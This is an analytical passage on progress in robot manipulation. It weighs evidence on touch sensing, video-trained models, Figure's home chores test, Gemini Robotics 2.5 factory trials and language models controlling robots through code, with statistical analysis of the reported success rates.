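| *ForeTac-VLA* | 20 | 58.75% | 68.75% | 81.25% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | 10 | 26% | 42% | 70% |
| *TacPAC* | 20 | 22% | – | 64% |

Adding touch readings raised success by 10 to 18 percentage points in the three studies that report this effect separately. Better ways of using the readings added another 12 to 28 points in two of them. These methods mostly train the policy to predict the next touch readings, or improve how it combines touch with vision. The 70% in the table probably includes partial credit, because the same study reports a score of 47% on one task, which ten pass-or-fail trials can't produce.

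Touch helps most after the robot has hold of the object. *Learning Touch-Augmented Vision-Language-Action Models from Future Visual Supervision* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, a robot succeeded 71.25% of the time with its touch module and 28.75% without it. The robot picked up the objects every time with or without touch, so the difference came from the precise work that followed.

More sensing can also make a policy worse. *Physical AI* describes a system that controlled an arm and a hand with 12 degrees of freedom. When its developers fed touch readings directly into the policy for the whole arm and hand, success at picking and placing fell from 95% to 82%, although the same readings helped a policy that controlled only the hand. Deciding where to reach depends mostly on vision, so the touch readings may have interfered with that decision.

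These experiments can't show how much of ordinary manual work needs touch, because researchers chose most of the tasks to involve difficult contact. The results can also depend on how a policy was designed. *Dex-X* reports that a hand picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts with both senses, 11 without touch and 14 without vision. Grippers routinely pick up cubes using only cameras, so the low score without touch is probably due more to that policy's design than to any need for touch in the task.

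### Robots that learn from video

The strongest challenge to Brooks would be a robot that learned delicate work mainly from video. Several developers now start with a model that has learned to generate video and adapt it to control robots. These world-action models predict both what the camera will show next and how the robot should move. In simplified form,

$$p(z_{t+1},a_t\mid h_t)=p(z_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;p(a_t\mid h_t,z_{t+1})$$

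where *h* is everything the model has received and done so far, *z* is a compressed image of the next moment, and *a* is the movement that leads to it. Any video can help the model learn to predict images. To learn the movements, it normally needs recordings from robots, because a video of a hand doesn't contain commands for a robot's motors.

Runway, a company known for generating video, took this approach in *Praxis-1*, which introduces an openly available model meant to turn video training into control of real robots. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, trained a similar model on about 6,400 hours of recordings, some from cameras worn by people and some from robots. They report strong results on real robots with one arm, two arms and multi-fingered hands. Human video exposed the model to more situations, while robot recordings taught it movements that a robot could carry out.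 Training on both together worked best, with the main benefit in unfamiliar conditions.

LingBot-VA 2.0 relies even more on video. It compares successive frames and infers a compact description of the movement between them, so it can learn something about actions from videos that have no recorded robot commands. Zhang and colleagues report that it can then learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations, and sometimes needs none.

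These results count against the idea that video teaches robots little about using their hands. But neither design includes touch, and a task done with a multi-fingered hand doesn't necessarily require touch. A robot with a five-fingered hand can often pick up an object and put it down by sight alone.

*TacPAC* includes a more direct test, in which the original LingBot-VA competed on tasks with difficult contact:

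| Model | Uses touch | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| VITaL | Yes | 22% |
| LingBot-VA | No | 28% |
| π0.5 | No | 36% |
| Dream-Tac | Yes | 45% |
| T-Rex | Yes | 48% |
| TacPAC | Yes | 64% |

The two camera-only models, LingBot-VA and π0.5, never managed to insert the expansion card. Brooks's argument predicts this, because a slightly misaligned card can look almost the same as one about to slide in. But one of the models with touch did worse than both camera-only models, so touch does not replace broad visual training. The top three models combine touch with the kind of prediction that video-trained models use. TacPAC's developers ran the comparison, and LingBot-VA 2.0 might do better.

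Brooks is therefore probably right that video alone won't produce general dexterity, since ordinary adults do many tasks in which the decisive contact is hidden from view. But video is still useful for teaching a model to recognize objects and plan movements, and a company can add touch for the tasks that need it.

### Replacing touch with cameras or motors

Extra cameras can do some of the work of touch. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) tested a robot that had to pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard. It always had two wider camera views, and the researchers ran 60 trials with each combination of wrist camera and touch:

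| | No wrist camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| No touch | 13 successes (22%) | 28 successes (47%) |
| Touch | 43 successes (72%) | 39 successes (65%) |

A wrist camera more than doubled the success rate of the robot without touch, but touch helped more. Having both was no better than touch alone. Once the robot with a wrist camera had picked up the eraser, it usually finished wiping, both without touch (28 of 31 times) and with it (39 of 42).

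Another task resembles an example Brooks gave in reply to a reader. He said that a system without touch can't reach into a bag's hidden pocket, recognize the objects there and pull out the right one. The robot had a simpler task, retrieving an object from an opaque bag. It succeeded in 81.7% of trials with touch and no wrist camera, and in 50% with a wrist camera and no touch. Even 50% is higher than Brooks's example suggests. For inserting a plug, the success rates were 46.7% with touch and 33.3% with the wrist camera, a difference that could be due to chance.

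Developers can also use touch sensors during training and leave them off the finished robot. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained a policy called TacitTouch this way. In simulation, it averaged 77.5% success on four tasks using cameras alone. When the camera moved, the average fell to 58.5%, and success at inserting a tube fell from 92% to 58%. A robot like this would be cheaper and have fewer parts to break, but it would depend heavily on a good view.

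The current in a robot's motors gives a rough measure of force. But the current reflects only the torque at each joint, and a force of 1 newton 6 cm from the joint produces the same torque as 3 newtons 2 cm from it. A light touch near the fingertip can therefore produce the same reading at that joint as a firmer push near the knuckle. Readings from several joints can help distinguish the two, but they don't give the shape of the contact. Friction in the gears also hides light touches.

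Brooks accepts that sensors other than ordinary cameras could help robots become dexterous, but he says some of the sensing has to be in the skin. Boston Dynamics seems to agree, since Atlas's new hand has pressure sensors as well as joints that can detect contact.

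## Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure was one of the two companies Brooks criticized for planning to train humanoids on videos of people. On 17 September 2026, a year after his essay, Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model trained first on recordings of people and then on a smaller amount of data on particular chores. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do chores there without any training in those homes. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Robots using a model trained without the human recordings completed 35, or 8%, although Figure reports 9% in its text.

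The robot was the Figure 03, a humanoid 173 cm tall with a camera in each palm. Its fingertip sensors can detect forces as small as the weight of three grams, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026).

### Three chores

The scores and rules below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026) of Figure's write-up. Each model had 140 trials of each chore.

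| Chore | Rule for success | Time limit | With human recordings | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13–15 in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| Make a bed | Both pillows and both blanket corners at the head of the bed, blanket flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the blanket | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |

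Figure gave no partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the testers stopped the trial and counted it as a failure.

Under this rule, one missed toy fails the whole trial, so the robot completed only 40% of trials even though it handled single toys fairly reliably. If each of 14 toys has the same independent chance *q* of reaching the basket, the robot completes the task with probability *q*¹⁴, which equals 0.40 when *q* is about 94%. The same calculation for four towels gives 89% per towel, so the robot was probably better with a single toy than with a single towel, even though it did worse on the toy task as a whole. To complete 90% of toy trials, it would need to succeed with about 99.25% of toys, missing about an eighth as many as it does now.

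The robot is slow, at least with cloth. In Figure's demonstration videos, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person could do that in about a minute. The robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half, but a person handed it the basket. It is unclear whether anyone gave it this kind of help in the scored trials.

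Figure has apparently published totals for each chore but not for each home. The average is 14 trials per home, but 140 trials of a chore can't be divided evenly among 30 homes, so some homes must have had more trials of that chore than others. Figure's leaders say the robot succeeded in every home, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report that also describes the testing as blind. The leaders' claim would be true even if the robot had failed 13 of 14 trials in some homes.

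The missing breakdown also affects the margin of error. If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% range for the success rate would be 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home can share a floor, a bed and lighting, so they carry less information than trials in different homes. A standard correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number per home and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. If ρ were 0.1, the 420 trials would be worth about 183 independent ones, and the range would widen to 49–63%.

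Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes. That averages only 34 seconds per trial, so the video presumably leaves out most of the trials.

### Why a new home is a hard test

When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025, it called generalization, not agility or dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics. Laboratory tests often change one thing at a time, but in a new home the layout, lighting, objects and starting positions all differ at once.

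A bed's height affects how far the robot has to bend, and the gap beside the wall determines whether it can walk around to the far corner. A heavy blanket slides differently from a light one. Figure's testers also scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding before each trial, so the robot could not rely on a familiar starting arrangement. The robot also has to fit its whole body between pieces of furniture. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes the previous model side-stepping between a coffee table and a couch while handling objects.

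Several small losses can add up to a large one. If changes in layout, lighting, objects and starting position each left a robot with 85% of its usual successes, all four together would leave it with 52%, assuming their effects were independent. The combined loss can be larger when one change worsens the effect of another, for example when dim light makes an unfamiliar object harder to recognize.

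The test left out some of the difficulty of real homes. Each home had its own furniture, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, after checking that none of them appeared in its training data for the chores. 爱范儿 points out that rented homes may not have Lego on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that only the homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had trained it on all three chores in other places, with a separate version of the model for each chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model does not generalize at all. That goes too far, since the robot did work in rooms it had never been in. But the test provides no evidence that it can do a chore it has never practised.

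### What the human recordings added

The two models in Figure's main comparison had the same design, chore training and tests. One started from random weights, while the other had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human activity. The increase from 8% to 56% therefore measures the effect of training on Index. A forecaster who treated it as a year's progress would expect far too much from the next year.

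Random weights are also a weak starting point. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, and a comparison with a model that started the same way would have shown more clearly what the human recordings added. The gap would probably still have been large, because the ordinary vision-language model that Physical Intelligence tried on Holson's tasks never succeeded. In another Figure comparison, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes to a Helix 02 policy tested where it was trained, with half as much data on the chore.

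Figure collects Index through an app that pays people for recordings of everyday activities. It had tried to buy such data, but according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, vendors could not supply enough of it, or enough variety. More than 90,000 people now contribute each week, according to Fox, and they add about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or almost six years' worth a day. At that rate, Figure would need about 48 years to collect the 100,000 years in Goldberg's "data gap". It plans to collect recordings 100 times as fast, which would cut the time to about six months.

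Those hours are not equivalent to hours of robot data, but the home test is good evidence that they are still very useful. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the model did not train mainly on videos of those chores. Still, 1.9% of a dataset this large could include many thousands of hours of one chore.

Figure also trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the last. The models' error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the error of the model trained on the most data, and was accurate to within 0.54% of the total change in error. More data will probably bring further gains, but an eightfold range is short, and the trend does not show how many more beds the robot would make.

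The results also weaken Brooks's case against learning from human video, at least for this kind of housework. They have less bearing on his argument about touch, because a robot can pick up a towel or a soft toy with a fairly imprecise grip.

### The earlier test of π0.5

π0.5 controlled robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which put away dishes, wiped up spills and did other cleaning in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots. With kinds of objects that its training had covered, π0.5 followed instructions 86% of the time and succeeded 83% of the time, according to Physical Intelligence.

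The 83% is a success rate for individual objects, while Figure's 56% is for whole chores, so the two can't be compared directly. A robot with an independent 83% chance of putting away each toy would clear a room of 14 toys 7% of the time, whereas Figure's robot did so 40% of the time.

This result doesn't show that Helix 2.5 is better than π0.5. Figure's robot had up to a minute for each toy and could try again after a failed grasp, and toys may be easier to handle than dishes. Figure also trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, while a single π0.5 model followed many instructions. A fair comparison would need the same homes, objects, time limits and rule for success.

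### Who is in control

Robots on sale to households may depend much more on people than Figure's did in its test. Neo, the home robot from 1X, costs about $20,000. 爱范儿 says, without giving a source, that remote operators wearing virtual-reality headsets take over for almost anything complicated, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater. TechRadar's preview *Robots in 2026* cited early reports that most of what test versions of Neo could do relied heavily on teleoperation. Neither article gives the number of robots 1X has delivered or the share of their work that operators do.

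1X has told buyers that its staff can remotely guide Neo through chores it hasn't learned, in sessions the owner schedules. Telling them is much better than hiding the operator, who may be able to look around the owner's home. But buyers would also need to know how many minutes of remote help the robot requires per hour of work. If an operator controls the robot for the whole chore, a person is still doing the work. If each robot needs an operator 5% of the time, one person could in principle look after 20 robots, though fewer in practice because several might need help at once.

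The share could fall over time because 1X trains its models on recordings of its operators. Regular figures for the share would be among the most useful evidence for forecasting home robots, since they would show how quickly the robots were learning to work without human help.

People sometimes discover by accident that a person is controlling a robot. In a video described by TechRadar, one of the Tesla Optimus robots serving drinks at an event raised its hands to its head as if taking off headphones, then fell over. An operator had probably removed a headset while the robot was still copying their movements.

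The same question came up at the 2026 humanoid games in Beijing, where a person controlled the winning hand in the cable and bottle events. China Daily's August 2026 video *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* presents robots with dexterous hands as working without remote control in "competition arenas", but it does not name the competition. Both accounts could be accurate if some events allow operators and others do not.

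### What 56% means for a household

If the results were independent, a robot given all three chores every day would do them all properly on about 17% of days (0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67). 爱范儿's reporter suggests that a robot that could do 10 to 12 chores with a success rate of 80% to 90% would be close to ready for homes. By the same calculation, even a robot doing ten chores a day at 90% would fail at least one of them on about two days in three.

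An unreliable robot can still save time. The time a person spends on a chore with the robot's help is, on average,

$$T=c+(1-p)\,r$$

where *c* is the time needed to check the work, *p* is the robot's success rate and *r* is the time needed to fix a failure. Suppose a bed takes three minutes to make by hand and half a minute to check. If the robot succeeds 67% of the time and the person remakes the bed from scratch after every failure, the average is about a minute and a half, half the usual time. Toys could be even better despite the lower success rate. If the robot misses each toy independently, about 63% of its failures leave just one toy to pick up.

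All of this depends on whether people can leave the robot alone. Figure's testers could stop a trial for safety, so someone was presumably watching. If a parent has to watch while the robot folds four towels, *c* rises to more than five minutes, and folding them by hand would be quicker even if the robot never failed. The number of safety stops could matter more to a household than the 56%, but Figure's published totals do not separate them from harmless failures such as a missed toy.

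## Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz and factory reliability

Figure's robots completed a little over half of their trials in homes they had never been in. A factory robot does one job in a place its makers know well, but it has to do that job correctly thousands of times. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. In trials at Mercedes-Benz, humanoids running the model sorted car parts with a 96% success rate. That is high for a robot with multi-fingered hands, but probably still too low for a production line to rely on without people nearby.

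### Sorting brackets

The robots were Apollo 2 humanoids from the Texas company Apptronik. Their job was kitting, which means gathering the parts for each car in advance so that workers on the line don't have to look for them. An Apollo took metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the line would need them, and put each one in the matching container.

One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept and reports that the trials took place at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

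凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. The company has apparently not published the number of robots or interventions either. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of technical summaries, had no entry for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

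Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a margin of error for the 96%. The true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99% if the figure comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, but the range narrows to 94% to 97% if it comes from 480 in 500.

It is also unclear whether an attempt was one bracket or one full container. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the robot places 96% of brackets correctly, only 66% of containers will be filled correctly (0.96¹⁰). If it fills 96% of containers correctly, it must be placing about 99.6% of brackets correctly, which would be much more impressive.

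Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of extra training significantly improved the model's performance, which fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports his comments without figures. If the drop really was small, the result is encouraging, because moving a camera alone ruined the scores of several models in simulation.

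Progress has been fairly slow. Apptronik began working with Mercedes-Benz in March 2024, according to NASA, which helped with the company's early designs. A year later, its Apollo robots had been on trial in Kecskemét and Berlin for about a year (heise online's *Humanoid robots*), and Mercedes-Benz invested a low double-digit million-euro sum in Apptronik (Reuters' *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* (2025)). The project is still a proof of concept two years and eight months after the work began. Mercedes-Benz is also not a neutral customer, because it has a financial interest in the robots doing well.

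### More than 200 other tasks

The models have changed quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, 103 days before version 2.5. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body of a humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. The robot could also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with its SharpaWave hands. Parada acknowledged that the robot's movements needed to be faster.

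Gemini Robotics 2's results were uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Apollo, using a different make of hand, succeeded 68.4% of the time on one whole-body pick-up task. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports success rates of 89.6% for inserting objects with a two-jaw gripper but only 40% for sealing a ziplock bag with a multi-fingered hand.

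Google DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. It says that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% means a doubling, for example from 30% to 60%. 智东西 gives the rates for seven tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
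| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

All seven rates more than doubled, so these are probably among the largest improvements. The earlier model scored zero on many of the tasks, perhaps because it had little or no training on them. The last few rows are more useful for judging dexterity. Even on tasks that Google DeepMind chose to publish, the robot fails nearly half the time at sweeping and more than half the time at folding trousers. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, nevertheless advertises "human-level dexterity", which Parada had described in July as something the company was still working towards.

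Part of the improvement came from a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. It turned images of real scenes into simulations of them, where the robot could practise thousands of variations. It also analysed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. Engineers used to do most of this work, so better general-purpose models could speed up progress in robotics even if nobody collects more robot data.

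### What 96% means over a shift

One commenter quoted by 智东西 said that on an assembly line the missing 4% is what matters. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a robot does one cycle of its job every minute for eight hours, or 480 cycles. If each cycle succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{average failures}=480\,(1-p),\qquad P(\text{no failures})=p^{480}$$

At 96%, the robot fails about 19 times per shift, and its chance of finishing a shift without a failure is about one in 320 million. To have an even chance of doing so, it would need a success rate of 0.5^(1/480), or about 99.86%.

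| Success rate per cycle | Average failures per shift | Chance of a faultless shift |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 19.2 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 99.86% | 0.7 | About 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Going from 96% to 99.86% means cutting failures by a factor of about 28, or halving them nearly five times. Physical Intelligence's method of training robots on their own attempts roughly halved failures on its tasks. If another developer could repeat that gain several times, the target might be fairly close. But the remaining failures tend to be rare and awkward, so each halving could be harder than the last.

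A factory may not need a faultless shift if failures are quick to fix. SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of failures in early warehouse picking robots needed a person for six minutes each. At that rate, 19 failures per shift would take up about 46 minutes of someone's time, so one worker could look after several robots.

### When failures cluster

Real failures are rarely independent. A delivery of oily brackets or a patch of sunlight on a bin could cause repeated failures all morning. Suppose the robot fails in 20% of cycles on one shift in five, when conditions are bad, and never fails on the other four. Its overall success rate is still 96% and it still averages 19.2 failures per shift, but all the failures happen on the bad shift, which has about 96 of them.

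More generally, if *p* varies from shift to shift, the chance of a faultless shift is the average of *p*⁴⁸⁰, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p^{480}\right]\;\ge\;\left(\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^{480}$$

so variation between shifts can only raise the chance above what the simple calculation gives. This doesn't always help the factory. Engineers can often find and remove the cause of a cluster, and a manager can put a person on the job when conditions are bad. But a person can keep up with 19 failures spread over a day more easily than with 96 in one shift, which could leave the line short of parts.

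Kitting can also produce clusters of errors. If the robot skips a bracket without noticing and continues through the list, every later bracket could end up with the wrong car.

Clustering also makes short trials less trustworthy. In the example above, a one-day trial would have an 80% chance of recording no failures and a 20% chance of making the robot look much worse than it is. A factory would learn more from 500 attempts spread over a month than from 500 in one day.

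### When the robot catches its own mistakes

A robot that drops a bracket can pick it up and try again. If it notices a share *d* of its failures, and a second try succeeds with probability *r*, the failure rate after one retry is

$$f=(1-p)(1-d\,r)$$

With *p* at 96%, the results over a 480-cycle shift are:

| Failures noticed | Success of second try | Failures left per shift | Chance of a faultless shift |
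|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 10.0 | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 96% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 100% | 96% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 100% | 50% | 9.6 | Under 0.01% |

A robot that detected every mistake and retried once would have close to an even chance of a faultless shift, without any improvement in its basic skill. If it detected only 90% of its mistakes, even unlimited retries would leave about two failures per shift. A bracket that was hard to grasp once may well be hard to grasp again, and the last row covers this case.

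Parada says that the July version of the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can correct itself when a step fails. Its ability to judge what is happening is still limited. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding when an event occurs, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, but 57.4% at classifying how far a task has progressed. Neither figure measures how often the model would notice a missing bracket. A factory could also catch some mistakes with much simpler equipment, such as a scale that weighs each container.

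The published 96% may already include retries. If so, it reflects some of this potential improvement, and the remaining failures are ones the robot missed or couldn't fix.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure has published more about how long its robots worked for BMW than Google DeepMind has about the Mercedes-Benz trials. In November 2025, the company said its previous model, the Figure 02, had run for more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped produce over 30,000 cars. In each cycle, a robot placed three parts on a fixture to within 5 mm, and conventional robot arms then welded them.

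These totals work out to 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. Figure's target was 84 seconds per set. The robot may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the line, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean it was slow.

Figure's other targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human interventions. It apparently did not publish how often people intervened. At 99%, a robot loading 720 parts in a ten-hour shift would misplace about seven. Figure also said the robot's forearm broke most often, because it packs joints, cables and heat into a small space.

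The BMW deployment is better evidence of endurance than the Mercedes-Benz trials, because a robot can't load 90,000 parts in a short, hand-picked demonstration. The Mercedes-Benz task may be harder for the policy, because loose brackets can lie in any position. Both companies reported their own results, and neither has released a failure log that outsiders could check.

### Less variety, more reliability

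In a factory, engineers can control nearly everything that made homes hard for Figure's robots. The bins stay in the same place, the lighting is steady, and the robot may handle the same few dozen kinds of part for years. Developers can therefore spend weeks training a robot for a single job, whereas a household robot would need that kind of practice for hundreds of chores. Training for a specific task can greatly improve reliability. In Google DeepMind's (2026) tests of its smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another as the hours of data per task increased.

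Failures also have different consequences in a factory. A robot that leaves a toy on the floor at home has still saved a parent some work. If a line produces a car every minute and has no spare parts ready, a six-minute recovery delays six cars. A kitting robot can build up a stock of filled containers, so an occasional mistake need not stop the line if someone finds it in time. A robot loading a welding fixture has much less room for error because the welding arms can't start until it finishes, so kitting is probably a better first job.

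Jörg Burzer, then the Mercedes-Benz board member responsible for production, told WardsAuto that it was important to choose the right tasks, "repetitive and hazardous" ones. There is a strong case for giving hazardous work to a robot. Conventional machines have done repetitive work well for decades, so the case for using a humanoid there is weaker.

If brackets always arrive facing the same way, a fixed arm can move them faster and more reliably than a humanoid. If they arrive loose, an arm with a camera and a simple gripper, or a magnet for steel parts, may be enough. The kitting job doesn't obviously need five-fingered hands that cost over $100,000 a pair. It may not need legs either, and Apptronik has offered the original Apollo without them, as a torso on a fixed mount.

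The main cost of a conventional machine is often designing and installing it. If that costs $500,000 and the machine moves five million parts before the factory changes the car model, the cost is 10 cents per part. If it moves only 100,000, the cost is $5 per part. A humanoid makes more sense in the second case, especially if the factory can retrain it for the next job instead of rebuilding the work area. It also makes sense where a robot has to share tools and narrow aisles with people. Safety matters as much as skill there, and Google DeepMind says a new method of steering the robot's movements raised its rate of completing tasks safely near people by 43%.

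Other companies are interested but cautious. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 Apollos in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Apptronik is collecting more training data at a 90,000-square-foot (8,400 m²) site in Austin (Abdullahi, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, 2026). Volvo has begun training humanoids from another maker, Hexagon, for repetitive and strenuous jobs at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. Volvo wants them in production by mid-2027 (Guyot, *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*, 2026).

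## Language models that control robots by writing code

The robots at Mercedes-Benz ran a model that Google DeepMind had built for robotics. General-purpose language models, which companies sell mainly for programming and office work, can also control robots. They became much better at it in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and second in its Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But on the hardest tasks in one real-robot test, the leading language model fails about nine times in ten.

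The ranking matters for forecasts because a general model's skill at handling objects doesn't depend only on how quickly robot companies can collect recordings. If robots improve whenever general AI does, forecasts based on robot data could greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

### From a picture to a movement

In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) traces the idea back to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to produce the movements. A year later, Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can specify gripper positions without a separate robot model. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint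 a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the results were good by the fifth attempt.

Setups vary, but putting a block in a bowl typically works like this:

1. A program called a harness gives the model the goal and a list of functions it can use, such as taking a picture, moving the gripper to a position and closing it.
2. The model takes a picture and estimates where the block and the bowl are.
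3. It writes a short program that moves the gripper above the block, lowers it, closes it and lifts.
4. The harness runs the program. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles for each position and drives the motors.
5. The model takes another picture. If the block is still on the table, it changes the position or the angle of approach and tries again.
6. It can save notes and code that worked for the next attempt.

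Working out the joint angles is called inverse kinematics, and engineers have done it for decades. For a flat arm with two segments of length *a* and *b*, reaching a point at distance *d* from the shoulder requires an elbow angle φ given by

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{a^2+b^2-d^2}{2ab}$$

If both segments of a robot arm are 30 cm long and the block is 40 cm away, the elbow must be at about 84 degrees. If the block is 5 cm further away, the elbow must open to about 97 degrees. The language model only has to supply the position, so it can use an arm it has never controlled before.

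The functions a model is given can greatly affect how well it controls a robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When the model could only choose ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

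Letting models try again is just as important. According to Daily AI News, researchers had twelve leading models write robot programs in early 2026, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. The researchers improved the results by having models produce several solutions, debug them and build a library of reusable functions. In a test by Anthropic that June, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier, though it still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

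### What a rating of 2051 means

Playground rates policies by comparing their scores on the same benchmarks. The scale works like a chess rating. If policy A has rating *R*_A and policy B has rating *R*_B, then

$$\text{odds that A outscores B}=10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Doubling the odds takes about 120 points. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051 and π0, Physical Intelligence's first general model, is rated about 1250, so the odds are about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor.

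These odds are about which policy scores higher on a benchmark, so a policy can win nearly every comparison while failing most of its attempts, as long as the other policy fails even more often. π0 is now easy to beat on some tests. On a leaderboard run by NVIDIA, it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts in one set of trials (6.4%), 16 of 840 in another (1.9%) and 1 of 220 in a third (0.5%).

Suppose a new policy has a true success rate of 4% on that last set, and each policy gets 220 attempts. The new policy would average about nine successes and π0 about one. The odds of the new policy outscoring π0 would be about 200 to 1, even though it would fail about 96% of the time.

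Playground also reports a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% over the next three months. That is a large improvement, but more than half the tasks are still below 80%.

### One in ten on real robots

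The figure for the hardest tasks comes from RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original benchmark, which has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, six for each of three models of two-armed robot. Policies can train on 100 demonstrations per task and then get ten trials.

Before each trial, a tester lines up the objects with a saved picture so that every policy starts from the same arrangement. Three people score each recording double-blind and give partial credit for completed steps. Chen and colleagues also use hidden arrangements to catch policies that developers have tuned to the public ones. A non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding.

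These safeguards are better than those in most robot tests, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one task. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 40%.

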